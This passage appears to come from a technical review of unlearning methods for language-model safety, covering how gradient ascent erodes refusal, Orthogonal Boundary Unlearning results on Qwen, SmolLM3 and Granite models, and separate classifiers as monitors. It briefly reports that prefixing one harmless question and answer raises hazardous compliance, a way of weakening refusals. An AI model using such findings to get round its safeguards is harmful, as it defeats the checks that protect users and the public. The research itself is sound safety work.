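where $H$ describes how the loss curves. Near a low point the first term is close to zero. If the loss curves upwards along $d$, the second term is positive, so the step makes the model less safe. Gradient ascent takes no account of this when it chooses a direction.

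Other methods did less damage. NPO's average closure was −1.3. RMU's was near zero, but RMU left the codes easy to pick out from decoys, so it had little effect in this setup. Sweeney's method subtracts the weight changes that taught the model the codes, along with an estimate of how later safety training altered them. It kept much more of the refusal behaviour than subtracting the original changes alone.

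The reference model is the experiment's most interesting test of the claim that a model must know what it avoids. It had never learned the codes, yet it refused more firmly than the model that had. To refuse, it had to recognise the projects, which safety training had taught it to do, but it did not need to know their secrets. The damage from gradient ascent was therefore a side effect of the method, and a developer who applies unlearning after safety training needs to test refusal again.

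### Unlearning that strengthens refusal

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning has nearly the opposite effect. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, wanted to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge without harming the legitimate work next to it. The method starts from harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones, such as a request to check a security patch:

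1. Run the harmless questions through the model and collect the hidden states that enter a chosen set of weights.
2. Find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in those hidden states, and put them in a matrix $V$.
3. Train the model with gradient ascent on hazardous text, but multiply every weight change $\Delta W$ by a projection that removes those directions:

$$\Delta W' = \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

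Suppose harmless hidden states all lie along (1, 0). The projection turns a harmless state of (2, 0) into (0, 0), so the weight change does not affect it. The projection turns a hazardous state of (3, 4) into (0, 4), which the weight change can still affect. In the last quarter of the layers, where Ronchetti applied the method, the protected directions took up only about 8% of the available dimensions.

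On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with hazardous requests fell from 17.92% to 1.54%, a drop of 91.4%, and the model still complied with every harmless question in the test. But its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only moved from 49.32% to 48.01%. The method had changed what the model was willing to write and left almost all of the knowledge in place, as Ronchetti acknowledges. (A separate comparison of the same two models put the fall in compliance at 22.5% to 3.9%.)

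No part of the training text contained a refusal. Ronchetti's explanation is that Qwen already refused most hazardous requests, so making technical continuations less likely left refusal as the most probable reply. The result for SmolLM3-3B supports this. That model complied with nearly 99% of hazardous requests beforehand, and the same treatment did not teach it to refuse. The WMDP score of IBM's Granite-4.2-3B did fall, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

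The stronger refusals are also easy to weaken. Placing one harmless question and answer before a hazardous request raised the treated Qwen model's compliance from 1.5% to 15.8%, although the untreated model's rose to 37.4%. A relearning test of 100 steps did not raise the WMDP score, but the treated model had lost only about one point, so it had little to relearn.

### Recognition in a separate model

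Some people need a model that can recognise harmful content. Content moderators use models to find abuse, and a model that has seen little of it will miss more. A biosecurity researcher may want to know whether a proposed experiment is risky, and a security team whether a suspicious script is an attack. Monitors that read a model's hidden states also depend on that model representing harm.

A different model can recognize the harmful content instead. A developer who filters training data has to build a classifier for the restricted subject anyway. EleutherAI trained its classifier on about 198,000 documents, using a model far smaller than a modern chatbot. The token-filtering researchers trained classifiers that label individual words and take a small fraction of the compute of pretraining to run. With some retraining on conversations, classifiers like these could check prompts and replies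 for a main model that knows nothing about the subject.

This division has a clear safety advantage because a classifier only returns a score. Someone who steals it can't use it to generate a protocol, although it might help them search for hazardous documents. The division also answers part of the objection about pasted papers, because the classifier can flag them even if the main model doesn't recognise what they are.

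A separate classifier is also a weaker substitute because it takes more compute to run than a probe, and EleutherAI expects classifiers on prompts to stop many attacks but not all of them. A moderator may need to know why a post counts as a threat, and a biosecurity researcher may need to discuss which step of an experiment is the problem, but a classifier gives them only a score. A version of the main model that has the knowledge, such as one with a removable module switched on, would serve them better.

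Users of open-weight models can leave the classifier out. This matters less for hazardous facts if the developer has filtered the training data well, because the main model still contains little hazardous information. Neither measure prevents toxic language in this case, because the filtered model can still produce it.
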